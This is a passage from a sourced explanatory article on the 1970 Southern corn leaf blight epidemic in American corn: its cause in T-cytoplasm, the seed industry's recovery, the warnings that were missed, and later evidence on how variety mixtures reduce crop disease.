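Sidik writes in *Next pandemic could strike crops not people* that the 1970 blight destroyed more calories than the crop failures of the Irish famine in the 1840s. The size of a crop loss is therefore a poor guide to the hunger it causes. Doyle thought American reserves could probably have absorbed two very bad years of blight. The biologist Garrison Wilkes pointed out that the same failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

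### How pathologists found the cause

Plant pathologists already knew why the corn was dying by the time of the August panic. One early clue came from yellow leaf blight, the other disease whose toxin harms only T-cytoplasm corn. Before the epidemic, Deane Arny and a colleague at the University of Wisconsin planted inbreds that were genetically identical except that only some had T-cytoplasm. The plants with T-cytoplasm were susceptible to yellow leaf blight and the others were resistant. Because the plants had the same nuclear genes, the cytoplasm had to explain the difference. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) credits how quickly the cause was found partly to the openness of some people in the seed trade.

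Art Hooker noticed symptoms of Southern corn leaf blight in Illinois in the fall of 1969 and isolated race T from a cornfield there. By then the seed for 1970 was already in storage. Hooker, Dave Smith and Sung Lim ran their experiments in April 1970 and traced the susceptibility to T-cytoplasm. Their paper on the new race came out in August, the same month as the panic over the blight.

Smith later said, in an interview quoted in the discussion of *Blight is right*, that the experiments that defined the problem also revealed the solution. This is unusual in plant breeding. Breeders facing a new disease generally have to search for a resistance gene and then cross it into one line after another, which Smith thought could have taken ten more years of research. That wasn't necessary here because the ordinary version of the same corn was resistant.

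Some farmers saw the difference that summer. Pioneer had not yet converted its new hybrid, 3369A, to T-cytoplasm. One of its scientists, Terry Williams, gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres near Vincennes, Indiana. The field stood out so much that farmers drove in from all over to ask what he had done differently.

### Seed for the 1971 crop

The diagnosis came too late for the seed companies to change what they were growing in the summer of 1970. Nearly all of the country's hybrid seed came from the Midwest, where mother plants with T-cytoplasm were in the path of the blight. To have a larger supply of resistant seed by spring, the companies had to grow an extra crop over the winter.

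They did this in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, and the USDA arranged the Mexican government's cooperation. The Continental Grain Company, one of the world's largest grain traders, also offered land and help in Argentina. More than a month later, a USDA official replied that no seed firm could use the offer and that it was too late to grow seed there for the spring. Doyle suspects that the seed companies did not want such a large grain company in their business during a shortage.

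Accounts differ on how much resistant seed was available by planting time. Doyle writes that there was enough new seed for about 23 percent of the nation's corn, while Shike says there was enough for about half a crop. The two figures probably cover different seed. Doyle's covers new supplies of resistant seed, while Shike's includes "partially resistant" seed and seed the companies already had in stock. A blend of normal and T-cytoplasm seed would qualify as partially resistant, even though many of its plants were still fully susceptible. If the rest of Shike's half crop beyond Doyle's 23 percent was a half-and-half blend, for example, about 36 percent of all the plants in the 1971 crop would have had normal cytoplasm.

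Bauer's figures show that farmers in most regions planted 5 to 20 percent more normal-cytoplasm seed than forecasters had expected. Many farmers still planted T-cytoplasm seed in the spring of 1971, so Bruns's statement that the industry discontinued T-cytoplasm that year can only refer to the seed companies' new production.

The companies rationed the resistant seed by region. Much of it went to the South, as a buffer to stop the blight from moving north again. The companies sold susceptible seed in places where cool or dry conditions had limited the disease in 1970, such as Nebraska, Kansas, western Iowa, Michigan, Wisconsin, Minnesota and the Dakotas. Farmers in the middle of the Corn Belt received many of the blends. One of them complained in June that more than half of the stalks had blight.

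Sumner and Littrell, in *Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations on Epidemiology*, tested such blends in Georgia and found that yield losses were proportional to the share of T-cytoplasm plants. If a field of pure T-cytoplasm corn would have lost 40 percent of its yield, a half-and-half blend would have lost about 20 percent, the same total loss as planting each kind separately on half the land. Blending therefore spread the losses more evenly among farmers but did not reduce the total. Sending resistant seed to the places with the most disease could reduce it.

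Many farmers could not get the resistant seed they wanted. In May 1971 an Illinois farmer reported that only a quarter of his seed was resistant, and that some of his neighbors had even less. Some farmers paid two or three times the market price on a black market, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload of resistant seed. Others planted grain saved from their own hybrid crops, losing some of the hybrids' vigor. Companies also sold new resistant hybrids without their usual lengthy field testing.

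### The Corn Blight Watch

No one could predict how bad the blight would be in 1971. The USDA and NASA, with Purdue University, the University of Michigan and other agencies, set up the Corn Blight Watch to follow the disease through the season in seven Corn Belt states. Every two weeks, observers visited about 1,800 fields and rated the blight on a scale from 0 to 5. An Air Force jet photographed the region from 60,000 feet on infrared-sensitive film, which shows healthy plants as bright red and sick ones as pink or gray. A slower plane with an electronic scanner covered a smaller area.

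The aerial photographs were good for measuring serious damage but poor for early warning. Johannsen and Bauer, in *Corn Blight Watch Experiment Results*, found that analysts could separate moderately or severely blighted corn from healthy or slightly infected corn, but could not reliably tell all six levels of blight apart. Early infections are on the lower leaves, where the rest of the plant hides them from above. The effects of drought, insects and poor soil could also look like blight on the film. Observers on foot therefore provided the best information on how the disease was developing.

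By mid-July about 600 counties had blight, most of it mild. In the last week of August, Johannsen and Bauer put 20 percent of the corn area at moderate or severe levels and under 5 percent at very severe. Bauer's own summary gives just under 20 percent as moderate or severe and about 5 percent as severe. About another 55 percent had slight or mild infection. The fungus was therefore in most of the Corn Belt's corn, but the national yield was still the highest on record.

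The timing of infection explains much of this. Fields that had reached level 4 by late July averaged 69 bushels an acre, compared with 114 in fields without blight. Fields at level 4 in early September averaged 115, because by then the grain was nearly mature. Farmers had planted 10 days to two weeks earlier than usual, and the weather in June and early July was close to ideal for corn. A cool, dry spell that began in mid-July then slowed the fungus during the weeks when it could have done the most harm. In Sumner and Littrell's plots, corn sown in mid-April had more blight spots than corn sown in mid-March, which also supports the value of early planting.

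The pattern of infection in 1971 supports Bauer's view that this weather mattered more than the change of seed. The worst blight appeared in parts of the Corn Belt that had planted very little T-cytoplasm corn, while T-cytoplasm corn farther north and west mostly escaped. Farmers in the worst-affected areas had obtained more of the resistant seed because the 1970 blight had hit them hard. That seed must still have prevented a good deal of damage there, but it was not enough to protect the whole crop, and Bauer thought that a warmer, more humid summer would have brought more blight.

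NASA reported that corn prices seemed to fluctuate less because people knew someone was carefully monitoring the blight, an effect the organizers had not expected. By late July the USDA could also check reports of widespread blight against the survey's own fields, which it had no comparable way to do in August 1970. Very few of those fields had more than mild infections.

### What the recovery depended on

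By the spring of 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone, and the blight caused by race T was practically over. Seed companies had to know that T-cytoplasm made corn susceptible and normal cytoplasm did not, but they could produce resistant seed without knowing how the toxin acts on URF13, which biologists worked out later.

The companies also already had a replacement. Breeders had to keep a version of each sterile inbred with normal cytoplasm to supply its pollen, and that version was resistant. Companies could use it as the mother, pull its tassels, and make essentially the same hybrid as before. If the susceptibility had been in a nuclear gene shared by all the popular inbreds, the normal-cytoplasm versions would have been susceptible too, and breeders would have had to cross a new gene into every line.

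Even with the right parents, companies still had to multiply the seed. They began with the winter crops, and the fields they grew in the summer of 1971 supplied farmers for 1972. Corn varieties can be replaced this quickly because farmers buy new hybrid seed every year and one acre of seed corn can plant many acres of grain.

Competition among seed firms also helped, although it had not stopped them from all adopting T-cytoplasm. They had converted their hybrids to it at different speeds, which is why Pioneer still had 3369A. Funk Brothers, an Illinois company, had noticed as early as 1968 that popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and to milder strains of blight, and had gone back to an older kind of hybrid. In October 1970 it raised the price of its best resistant seed by 17 percent, to nearly $30 for a fifty-pound bag.

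Public institutions, including the universities of Illinois and Wisconsin, Purdue, the USDA and NASA, did much of the diagnosis and monitoring. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned*, which disputes the usual view that breeders made a grievous error, treats the recovery as an example of public research done well. These researchers could identify the cytoplasm to avoid, but replacing it nationwide required seed stocks and fields that only seed companies had.

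Finally, seed companies had to hire detasseling crews again, which added to the cost of seed. The average price of hybrid seed corn rose from $13.70 a bushel in 1969 to $25 in 1974, which Doyle attributes to the difficulty of producing resistant seed. Many of the new workers were teenagers, and Pataky told Shike that the blight was why generations of them had spent their summers pulling tassels.

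## What was known before 1970, and whether the epidemic was an avoidable mistake

Seed companies grew the seed for the 1970 crop in fields they planted in the spring of 1969. A company that wanted to sell resistant seed in 1970 therefore had to choose mother plants with normal cytoplasm, and arrange for crews to detassel them, about a year before the epidemic. By then researchers had noticed disease problems in T-cytoplasm corn in the Philippines and in Wisconsin, but nobody isolated race T in the United States until the fall of 1969.

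### Reports from the Philippines

In 1962 and 1965, two Philippine plant breeders reported that the blight fungus was severely damaging some of their hybrid corn. *Altered Harvest* (Doyle, 1985) says that they had seen the damage as early as 1957, and that the hybrids came from American inbreds with T-cytoplasm. Others in the country were working with similar corn. Cabanting's *The reaction to Helminthosporium leaf spot and pollen fertility of crosses*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of the Philippines Los Baños, describes a 1962 wet-season trial that tested how crosses between local inbreds and a line with sterile cytoplasm reacted to the same fungus.

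Bruns writes that the mutation behind the American epidemic was discovered in the Philippines in 1961. That may be right, but it is hard to check, because the race T isolates in surviving collections all date from within a few years of the epidemic.

A careful reader in 1962 could have explained the reports in two ways. T-cytoplasm might weaken corn in a hot, wet climate, which would matter little in Iowa. Or the Philippines might have a form of the fungus that American corn had never encountered and that could do serious damage if it spread.

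Art Hooker and his colleagues at Illinois checked the reports in 1963. They exposed the inbreds that had done badly in the Philippines to the fungus, using versions with normal cytoplasm and with T-cytoplasm. They found no difference between the two versions because the fungus they used was not race T, and they did not publish the result.

Since the inbreds were the same, this negative result meant that either the Philippine environment or the Philippine fungus must have caused the damage. Finding out which would have required testing the Philippine fungus, either in the Philippines or in a secure greenhouse. Hooker was well placed to see this. In a chapter on corn rust in Browning's *Disease Consequences of Intensive and Extensive Culture of Field Crops* (1969), he described plants that were highly resistant to some races of the rust fungus and fully susceptible to others. But the genes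 responsible were in the nucleus, and he had no comparable example involving the cytoplasm.

Donald Duvick of Pioneer favored the first explanation. In 1965 he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had reported or noticed a difference between T-cytoplasm and normal cytoplasm in the United States. He suggested that the Philippine damage was a side effect of reduced plant vigor, made worse by the local environment. His statement about the United States rested on years of commercial use, but only with American strains of the fungus, so it could not rule out a more dangerous strain elsewhere.

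### Yellow leaf blight in Wisconsin

The next sign came from a different disease, which Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues called yellow leaf blight. In the fall of 1967 a seed producer near the Hancock research station in Wisconsin noticed unusual symptoms on his corn. Worf took samples and traced the disease to a *Phyllosticta* fungus. The following spring was cool and wet, and the blight became a problem for farmers who grew corn every year on low ground. Seed producers had even more trouble, with severe blight on the T-cytoplasm mother plants in their fields but little on the father plants in neighboring rows.

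The mothers and fathers were different inbreds, so their nuclear genes could have explained the contrast. Deane Arny and his colleague Worf ruled this out in a trial of matched inbreds. Anyone who saw the results knew the cytoplasm could determine whether corn was susceptible to a disease.

Worf presented the findings to seed producers in the fall of 1968, in time for them to change their 1969 seed fields. He suggested that they return to normal cytoplasm for seed intended for vulnerable sites. A man at the back stood up and asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf later learned that this was Clyde Black of Iowa, the chief distributor of inbred seed to the trade. Worf wrote this account in 2020, and his memory of the dates was imperfect. He says Southern corn leaf blight devastated the Corn Belt "the next year", but it did so two years later. His paper with Arny on yellow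 leaf blight was not published until 1970, so in 1968 producers who missed the meeting would have had to hear of the results from someone else.

Anyone who knew of both the Philippine reports and the Wisconsin experiment would have had good reason to worry. Two different fungi had done unusual damage to corn with the same cytoplasm, and most American corn had that cytoplasm. The common mechanism was still unknown, since researchers did not identify the toxin of the yellow leaf blight fungus until 1973, according to the Joint Genome Institute. But the pattern alone would have justified growing some seed with normal cytoplasm as insurance.

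Following Worf's advice exactly would probably not have prevented the epidemic. The advice applied to sites vulnerable to yellow leaf blight, a disease of cool, wet weather, whereas the worst losses in 1970 were in the Southeast. Companies would have had to draw a broader conclusion than Worf did.

### The last season before the epidemic

Race T may have been in the Midwest by then. Doyle writes that in the summer of 1968 a disease rotted ears on a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa, and that scientists mistook it for a combination of yellow leaf blight and charcoal rot. In late 1969, ears rotted inside their husks and stalks fell over in a few fields in southern Iowa, then in Illinois and Indiana. One scientist noticed that only certain hybrids were susceptible.

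Most experts were thinking about other risks. Browning's volume, published that December, collects papers from a 1967 symposium on the disease risks of intensive farming. Browning, a plant pathologist at Iowa State University, asked whether Corn Belt agriculture was "reasonably free from unnecessary risk", but noted that corn had largely escaped widespread epidemics. The agronomist J. W. Pendleton pointed to University of Illinois plots that had grown corn for 93 years in a row, with plants that had never looked healthier.

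In his chapter on rust, Hooker warned that replacing four-parent hybrids with two-parent ones would reduce genetic diversity, which he called "potentially dangerous". He expected seed companies to quickly replace any hybrid that proved highly susceptible. This was reasonable for rust, because other hybrids had different nuclear genes, but it failed for the blight in 1970 because most possible replacements also had T-cytoplasm.

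In the spring of 1970, Hooker warned that most of the corn crop was "uniformly susceptible and exposed" to a dangerous pathogen, but it was too late for companies to grow more resistant seed. If the warning had appeared in print before August, it might still have helped some farmers, who could have planted corn sooner or put some of the land into soybeans.

In August 1971 Hooker told a meeting of agronomists that seed companies had not known of the susceptibility in time to inform customers or change their production for 1970. His statement fits the dates for race T but leaves out the warning about yellow leaf blight. In 1982 William Brown, the chairman of Pioneer, made a broader claim in *Genetic Diversity and Genetic Vulnerability*, that the 1970 epidemic taught breeders for the first time that genes outside the nucleus also determine susceptibility. If Worf's account is accurate, an audience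 of seed producers had already heard this in 1968.

### The Academy's diagnosis

The National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972) contains the best-known verdict on the epidemic. The committee, which included Hooker, blamed "a quirk in the technology" that had made American corn plants "as alike as identical twins" in one respect, so whatever made one plant susceptible made them all susceptible.

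The committee's main purpose was to warn about other crops, most of which it called "impressively uniform genetically and impressively vulnerable". Six varieties covered 68 percent of the cotton area, and six covered 56 percent of the soybean area. The committee traced this uniformity to "powerful economic and legislative forces". Food companies preferred one kind of crop, and government marketing orders called for specific kinds of fruits and vegetables. Brown lists similar pressures: harvesting machines work best on uniform plants, seed certifiers require uniformity, and farmers tend to see it as a sign of good breeding.

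The evidence strongly supports the committee's explanation of the corn epidemic, since matched plants with normal cytoplasm resisted race T. Its wider argument about a narrow genetic base has weaker support. The committee observed, in a passage quoted in The Sun's *Tarnished Gold*, that much of the narrowing had taken place before 1960 and that all the serious, widespread corn epidemics had come since, which it called "possibly not accidental". But T-cytoplasm spread during the same years, and both yellow leaf blight and Southern corn leaf blight damaged plants with it most. We therefore cannot tell from the timing whether the small number of inbreds was also to blame.

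Crops with a broad genetic base have also failed, as the American chestnut did. Brown writes that in the early 1950s a tropical rust spread across East Africa and threatened corn growing there. The local varieties were extremely variable, but all of them were susceptible, and farmers needed resistant corn from the Caribbean and Mexico. Brown's company was one of the largest sellers of uniform hybrids, but his point that diversity has to include resistance to protect a crop agrees with the committee's account of how race T spread.

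The committee was lenient about the missed signs. It noted that neither Philippine paper had warned of a possible epidemic, and suggested that the two breeders did not want to extrapolate and probably thought their tropical conditions were unlike those of the major corn-growing regions. That explains why the breeders might not have raised the alarm, but not why nobody in the United States tested the Philippine fungus.

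### The case for bad luck

Textbooks have often been harsher than the committee, treating the epidemic as a catastrophic mistake by breeders who did not understand the dangers of uniformity. The plant pathologists Balint-Kurti and Pataky reject this view in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024), calling the epidemic a "particularly unfortunate, unusual, and unlucky consequence" of a technology meant to make seed production more efficient.

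Much of the record supports them. Neither the early yield trials nor Hooker's 1963 test revealed a problem, most other sterile cytoplasms turned out to be resistant, and race T appears to have arisen only once.

But the corn epidemic had a precedent in oats. Within thirty years of breeders introducing a gene called *Pc-2*, a relative of the corn blight fungus caused an epidemic, Victoria blight, in oats that carried it. Condon and colleagues describe both epidemics as cases of a fungus evolving to exploit a weakness that breeders had introduced. *Pc-2* was in the nucleus, so the oat epidemic gave no specific reason to suspect T-cytoplasm, but it did show that a useful trait could make a whole crop susceptible to a new disease.

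The toxin genes may also be much older than T-cytoplasm corn, since Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018) report in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery* that ancestral species have them. If so, chance may have determined when a corn fungus acquired the genes, but planting T-cytoplasm corn across the country ensured that any fungus with such a toxin, including the yellow leaf blight fungus, would have plenty of susceptible plants.

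Bad luck helps to explain why the cytoplasm that companies chose turned out to be susceptible, but not why they put nearly the whole crop at risk at once. T-cytoplasm was a sensible option for each company, and each made its own choice. No company decided that 85 or 90 percent of American corn should share a cytoplasm.

A company that kept some of its seed in normal cytoplasm had to pay detasseling crews every summer. Terry Williams, the former Pioneer scientist, told Shike that profit margins on seed were thin before the blight. Farmers could not see the difference between the two kinds of seed, so they had little reason to pay more for the safer one. If an epidemic came, the company would have resistant seed to sell at a good price, as Funk Brothers did in 1970. But most of the benefit of a safer national crop would go to other people. If a company with 2 percent of the market kept a tenth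 of its seed in normal cytoplasm, the national share of T-cytoplasm would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. A company that used T-cytoplasm was also unlikely to lose many customers in an epidemic, since most of its competitors' corn would fail too.

Adopting T-cytoplasm in the 1950s was reasonable given what breeders knew. By the end of 1968 there was enough evidence to justify a hedge, and failing to make one was the avoidable part of the disaster. A modest hedge would have reduced the losses but not prevented the epidemic. Someone would also have had to pay for it, and no public agency or trade body was tracking how much of the crop shared a cytoplasm.

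### The farmers' lawsuits

Some farmers sued seed companies over their losses. The main case, *Lucas v. Pioneer, Inc* (1977), reached the Supreme Court of Iowa. Nineteen Iowa farmers had sued 116 seed producers, including Clyde Black & Son, for $100 million. They argued that the seed was unfit for its purpose and that the companies knew, or should have known, that it was highly susceptible to disease. They also accused the companies of negligence for relying almost exclusively on it and failing to warn buyers. According to Doyle, they alleged that company officials had known of the weakness before 1969, "and perhaps as early as 1962", the year of the first Philippine paper.

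The trial judge limited the case to one farmer and one company, partly because each farmer had lost a different amount. In 1977 the Supreme Court of Iowa partly reversed this ruling. The farmers could proceed with a separate class action against each of the 13 companies that had sold them seed, but the other 103 companies were no longer defendants. Doyle incorrectly writes that the court dismissed the suit. Doyle also writes that some farmers later received settlements of court costs.

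The justices ruled only on who could sue whom, not on whether the seed was defective or what the companies had known, so the decision supports neither the charge of negligence nor the companies' defense. To prove negligence in choosing the seed, the farmers would have had to show that a company should have acted by the spring of 1969 on the Philippine papers and the Wisconsin findings.

### Crop diversity after 1972

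Like American seed companies, South African breeding programs gave up T-cytoplasm, withdrawing it after an outbreak there in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*, a review of corn leaf diseases in Africa. *Temporal Change, Frequency, and Spatial Distribution of Mating Types of Bipolaris maydis*, a study of the disease in China, reports that race O is once again the main form of the fungus worldwide.

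The Academy's committee had also recommended that farmers grow more varieties of each crop, that breeders use more diverse parents, and that the government collect and describe more of the world's disappearing crop varieties. In 1981 Duvick surveyed the leaders of 125 American breeding programs to find out what had changed, and 101 replied. Duvick's *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (1984) reports the results and compares the share of each crop planted with its six leading varieties. For corn, it gives the share planted with hybrids that had one of the six leading inbreds as a parent.

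| Crop | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 68% | 38% |
| Soybeans | 56% | 42% |
| Wheat | 41% | 38% |
| Corn | 71% | 43% |

Cotton and corn had become much less concentrated, while wheat had hardly changed. Doyle cites the same 43 percent for corn as evidence that the country had done little since 1972. That share was still high, but it was much lower than the earlier 71 percent.

Duvick argues that such figures miss other kinds of diversity. By 1980 farmers had replaced nearly all the leading varieties of 1970, and breeders estimated that a successful corn hybrid lasted about seven years. Replacing varieties this often gives a disease less time to adapt to any one of them, but it would not have helped in 1970, because companies were putting T-cytoplasm into new hybrids as well as old ones. Breeders also had more than 7,600 corn hybrids in advanced trials. When sorghum downy mildew began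 attacking corn in Texas, they found good resistance in ordinary Corn Belt inbreds, while lines from several Caribbean and Central American varieties had none.

Most of the breeders said they were using more diverse parents than in 1970. They did not consider genetic vulnerability a major threat at the time, but thought it potentially dangerous. They were judging their own work, and Duvick was a Pioneer breeder himself, so the changes in planted area are firmer evidence than their opinions.

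This kind of comparison has since become harder to make. The National Research Council reported that by 1993 many national agencies, including the US Department of Agriculture, had stopped collecting figures on the area planted to each variety. Seed companies kept their sales data and the pedigrees of their varieties largely private, so outsiders had trouble telling how many varieties shared parents or resistance genes.

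## When variety protects a crop from disease

By 1980 American farmers were dividing their corn, cotton and soybean crops among more varieties than in 1970. Whether that made another epidemic less likely depends on where a fungus's spores land and how many of the plants there it can infect.

### How resistant plants slow an epidemic

A spore that lands on a resistant plant usually fails to infect it, so each infected plant starts fewer new infections in a field that mixes resistant and susceptible plants. The resistant plants also intercept spores on their way to susceptible ones, which stand farther apart than they would if grown alone. Christopher Mundt, a plant pathologist writing in *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001), thinks the thinning of spores over this greater distance is probably the main reason mixtures have less disease.

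Neighboring plants may also affect how well a plant defends itself. *Genetic diversity* (Ridel, 2024), from the French research institute INRAE, mentions work on wheat and rice in which certain neighbors of the same species reduced a plant's susceptibility to disease by nearly 90 percent in some cases.

The simplest model ignores such effects and counts targets. Suppose one infected plant would infect $R_0$ others, on average, if every plant in the field were susceptible. Now let only a share $m$ of the plants be susceptible, mixed at random among resistant ones. Only a share $m$ of the spores that would have caused an infection now reach a plant they can infect, so each infected plant infects $mR_0$ others. After $k$ generations, one infected plant has led to $(mR_0)^k$ new infections. That number grows only if

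$$mR_0 > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad m > \frac{1}{R_0}.$$

With $R_0 = 5$, the threshold is 20 percent.

| Susceptible share of plants | New infections per infected plant | Generations until 10,000 new infections at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 7 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 11 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 42 |
| 20% | 1 | No growth |
| 10% | 0.5 | Dies out |

Doyle puts a generation of Southern corn leaf blight at ten days. At that rate, a field where half the plants are susceptible would take 110 days, most of a growing season, to reach 10,000 new infections. Replacing only a tenth of the plants delays the epidemic by about a week over ten generations. A seed company that had kept a tenth of its 1970 seed in normal cytoplasm would have saved those plants but hardly slowed the blight in the rest.

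On a logarithmic scale, the disease grows by $\ln R_0 + \ln m$ per generation, so each halving of the susceptible share $m$ lowers the growth rate by the same amount. K. J. Leonard derived a logarithmic rule of this kind for mixtures in 1969, and according to Mundt, experiments have confirmed it for several leaf diseases of small grains.

Mixing varieties also reduces the advantage a new race of the pathogen gains by overcoming a resistance gene. If ten varieties with ten different resistance genes share a field equally, a race that overcomes one of those genes can infect a tenth of the plants. With $R_0 = 5$ it dies out, whereas in a field of one variety it would multiply fivefold each generation. However, a race that overcomes several genes at once could spread through the mixture when simpler races could not. Mundt reports that limited field observations had found no rapid rise of such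 races, but that neither mathematical models nor experiments had settled the matter. Most of the models assume that a race grows more slowly with each additional gene it can overcome. Race T seems to have had such a disadvantage in fields without T-cytoplasm corn, but Mundt doubts that crop pathogens consistently do.

The model leaves out several factors. Weather changes $R_0$, so the threshold moves from year to year. If a wet summer doubles $R_0$ to 10, the susceptible share has to fall to 10 percent, while in a dry summer with $R_0 = 2$ a farmer could plant half the field with susceptible seed. Spores also blow in from other fields and can infect susceptible plants even where the disease could not sustain itself. A leaf disease can also spread repeatedly from leaf to leaf on one plant, where resistant neighbors do not block it. Above the threshold, the damage depends on how many generations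 the pathogen completes before harvest.

In Georgia trials of blended corn seed in 1971, Sumner and Littrell found yield losses proportional to the share of T-cytoplasm plants. If the normal plants had protected their neighbors, losses would have fallen faster than that share. The number of fungal generations may explain why they didn't. A half-and-half blend is well above the threshold if $R_0$ is 5, and given enough time the fungus would reach nearly all the susceptible plants. The researchers had also deliberately infected some plants in the plots, which gave the blight a head start.

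### Within fields, between fields and over time

Variety between fields protects a crop much less than variety within them when most spores fall close to home. Suppose a susceptible variety covers 20 percent of a district, but in fields of its own, and 80 percent of spores land in the field that produced them. Each infected plant then infects

$$5 \times (0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.2) = 4.2$$

others, compared with 1 if farmers had mixed the same plants at random across the district.

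Researchers in the Chinese province of Yunnan ran into this problem in the late 1990s while trying to control rice blast, a fungal disease that was severe on glutinous (sticky) rice but no longer serious on the widely grown hybrids. Farmers with susceptible varieties sprayed fungicide three to eight times a season. Zhu Youyong and colleagues, who describe the work in the Mew and colleagues volume, first planted different varieties in adjacent fields of about 0.07 hectares each, but blast was still severe on the susceptible ones. At another site in the same county, farmers planted one row of glutinous rice between every four rows of hybrid rice, as some of them had done since about 1983, and the disease fell sharply.

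In 1998 the researchers extended the farmers' pattern to all 812 hectares of rice fields in five townships, and in 1999 to 3,342 hectares in ten townships. They divided a field into three plots at each of 15 sites in 1998 and 30 in 1999, planting one plot with the mixture and one with each variety alone, and measured how much of the grain-bearing head the fungus had killed. In 1998, blast on the glutinous rice was 94 to 99 percent less severe in the mixture than where it grew alone. Blast on the hybrids was 1 to 25 percent less severe in the mixture that year, and 59 percent less severe on average in 1999.

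This is strong evidence that mixing reduced blast, because the comparison plots lay side by side and the result held in two seasons and two counties. One row in five happens to match the 20 percent threshold in the example, although nobody had measured $R_0$ in these fields. The mixtures produced 826 to 917 kilograms more rice per hectare than the hybrids alone, but this result is harder to interpret because the farmers had added the glutinous rows without removing any hybrid ones, so each hectare held more plants. Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which took part in the project, reports that the yield of the glutinous variety rose 89 percent. According to ECHOcommunity, a network for agricultural development workers, the researchers thought the taller glutinous plants might also have caught more light in the mixture, and not every combination of varieties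 the researchers identified controlled blast.

By 2000 farmers were using the method on 42,500 hectares. East Germany had already adopted variety mixtures on a larger scale, expanding them from none of its barley area in 1980 to 92 percent in 1990. Over the same years the severity of powdery mildew, another fungal disease, fell from 50 percent to 10 percent. Without a comparison region, these figures can't show how much of the decline the mixtures caused.

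Mundt argues that mixtures work better over large areas than in small experimental plots, partly because spores drift between neighboring plots and blur the difference. The way an epidemic travels may also matter. Let $r$ be the rate at which disease increases, and $b$ a measure of how steeply the number of spores falls with distance. If nearly all the spores stay among the leaves, the edge of the epidemic moves at a constant speed, $r/b$, and a mixture that halves $r$ halves the distance covered. If the wind lifts spores above the crop, the speed at distance $x$ from the source is $rx/b$, so the edge accelerates:

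$$x(t) = x_0\,e^{rt/b}.$$

When $rt/b$ reaches 4 in a field of one variety, the edge is 55 times as far out as it began. At the same time in a mixture with half the growth rate, it is about 7 times as far out. A model of spore movement applied to data from six rust epidemics predicted this kind of acceleration.

Changing varieties from one year to the next doesn't slow an epidemic already under way, because the field is still uniform in each season. It helps when the pathogen survives the winter but can't infect the next year's plants, which requires the two varieties to differ in resistance. The National Research Council warns that planting two crops in succession that share a genotype and the same pests has much the same effect as monoculture.

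Breeders can also put several resistance genes into the same plant, a method called pyramiding. Every plant in the field may then be identical, but a pathogen has to overcome all the genes together. Certain combinations of genes against stem rust gave wheat longer-lasting resistance. According to the National Research Council, as of 1993 the United States had not had a widespread stem rust epidemic since the late 1950s.

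### Results across many experiments

In *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, Gibson and Nguyen (2020) combined 102 studies of crops, animals, wild plants and bacteria, counting disease-causing microbes as parasites. The 55 crop studies, more than half of them on wheat, compared mixtures with single varieties.

| Type of study | Number of studies | Difference in parasitism with more diversity |
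|---|---|---|
| Crop experiments | 55 | 42% to 51% lower |
| Experiments on other hosts | 24 | About 18% lower |
| Surveys of natural populations | 22 | No consistent relationship |

The crop result is 51 percent if each experiment counts separately and 42 percent if the experiments are first averaged within each study. Only eight of the crop studies reported how much their results varied, but the result from those eight was similar to the result from the full set.

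The researchers' knowledge of their plants probably explains much of the gap between crops and other hosts. In 54 of the 55 crop studies, they knew which varieties were resistant, so they could mix plants that differed in resistance. In 22 of the 25 experiments on other hosts, they assembled populations without knowing which hosts were resistant. Crop mixtures with unequal shares of each variety also reduced disease more than equal mixtures, and over half of the unequal ones had a larger share of resistant plants. Gibson and Nguyen call the crop experiments a best case. They caution that most of the other hosts were animals, so some of the gap may come from differences between plants and animals.

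The lack of a pattern in nature doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments. A parasite that does best on the most common type of host will reduce that type and leave the population more varied. Heavily parasitized populations can therefore be diverse, even though diversity makes infection less likely. Gibson and Nguyen found some of the strongest positive correlations between parasitism and diversity in snails and their parasitic worms, where earlier work had shown this kind of selection.

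Researchers disagree about which parasites diversity protects against. Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019), in *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, analyzed 23 studies of hosts other than crops and found a moderate benefit whether or not the parasite could infect several host species. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, pooled their data with Gibson and Nguyen's, leaving out plants, for a total of 211 comparisons. The benefit was statistically significant only against parasites confined to one host species. The estimated benefit against other parasites was weaker and less certain. This fits the threshold model, since a parasite that can infect almost any host will encounter few resistant individuals even in a very varied population.

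Mixing varieties affects yield less than it affects disease. *Cultivar mixtures* (Reiss and Drinkwater, 2018), an analysis of 91 studies, found that mixtures yielded 2.2 percent more than their component varieties grown alone. *Unfolding the potential of wheat cultivar mixtures* (Borg, Kiær and colleagues, 2018) found a gain of 3.5 percent for wheat, and 6.2 percent under high disease pressure.

The wheat analysis compares each mixture with the average of its component varieties, not the best of them. If one variety yields 8 tons per hectare and another 7, an equal mixture with a 3.5 percent gain yields about 7.8. A farmer who knew which variety would do better would plant it alone. Mixtures are more attractive to a farmer who doesn't know, or who cares more about avoiding a bad year.

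Su, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Cultivar mixtures increase stability and productivity over time through asynchrony and complementarity*, found both benefits in a seven-year corn experiment in northwest China. Mixtures yielded more and varied less from year to year, partly because the varieties' yields did not rise and fall together, which means a lower correlation in the earlier variance formula. The benefit came from more than disease control, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a mixture would fare against a new pathogen.

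*Performance of elite and heritage germplasm in barley genotype mixtures* (2025), however, tested mixtures of modern and older barley types in eastern Scotland over three seasons and found no consistent reduction in disease. Adding a little of the older barley steadied yields, but the mixtures rarely yielded as much as the best modern varieties alone.

### What varied crops cost

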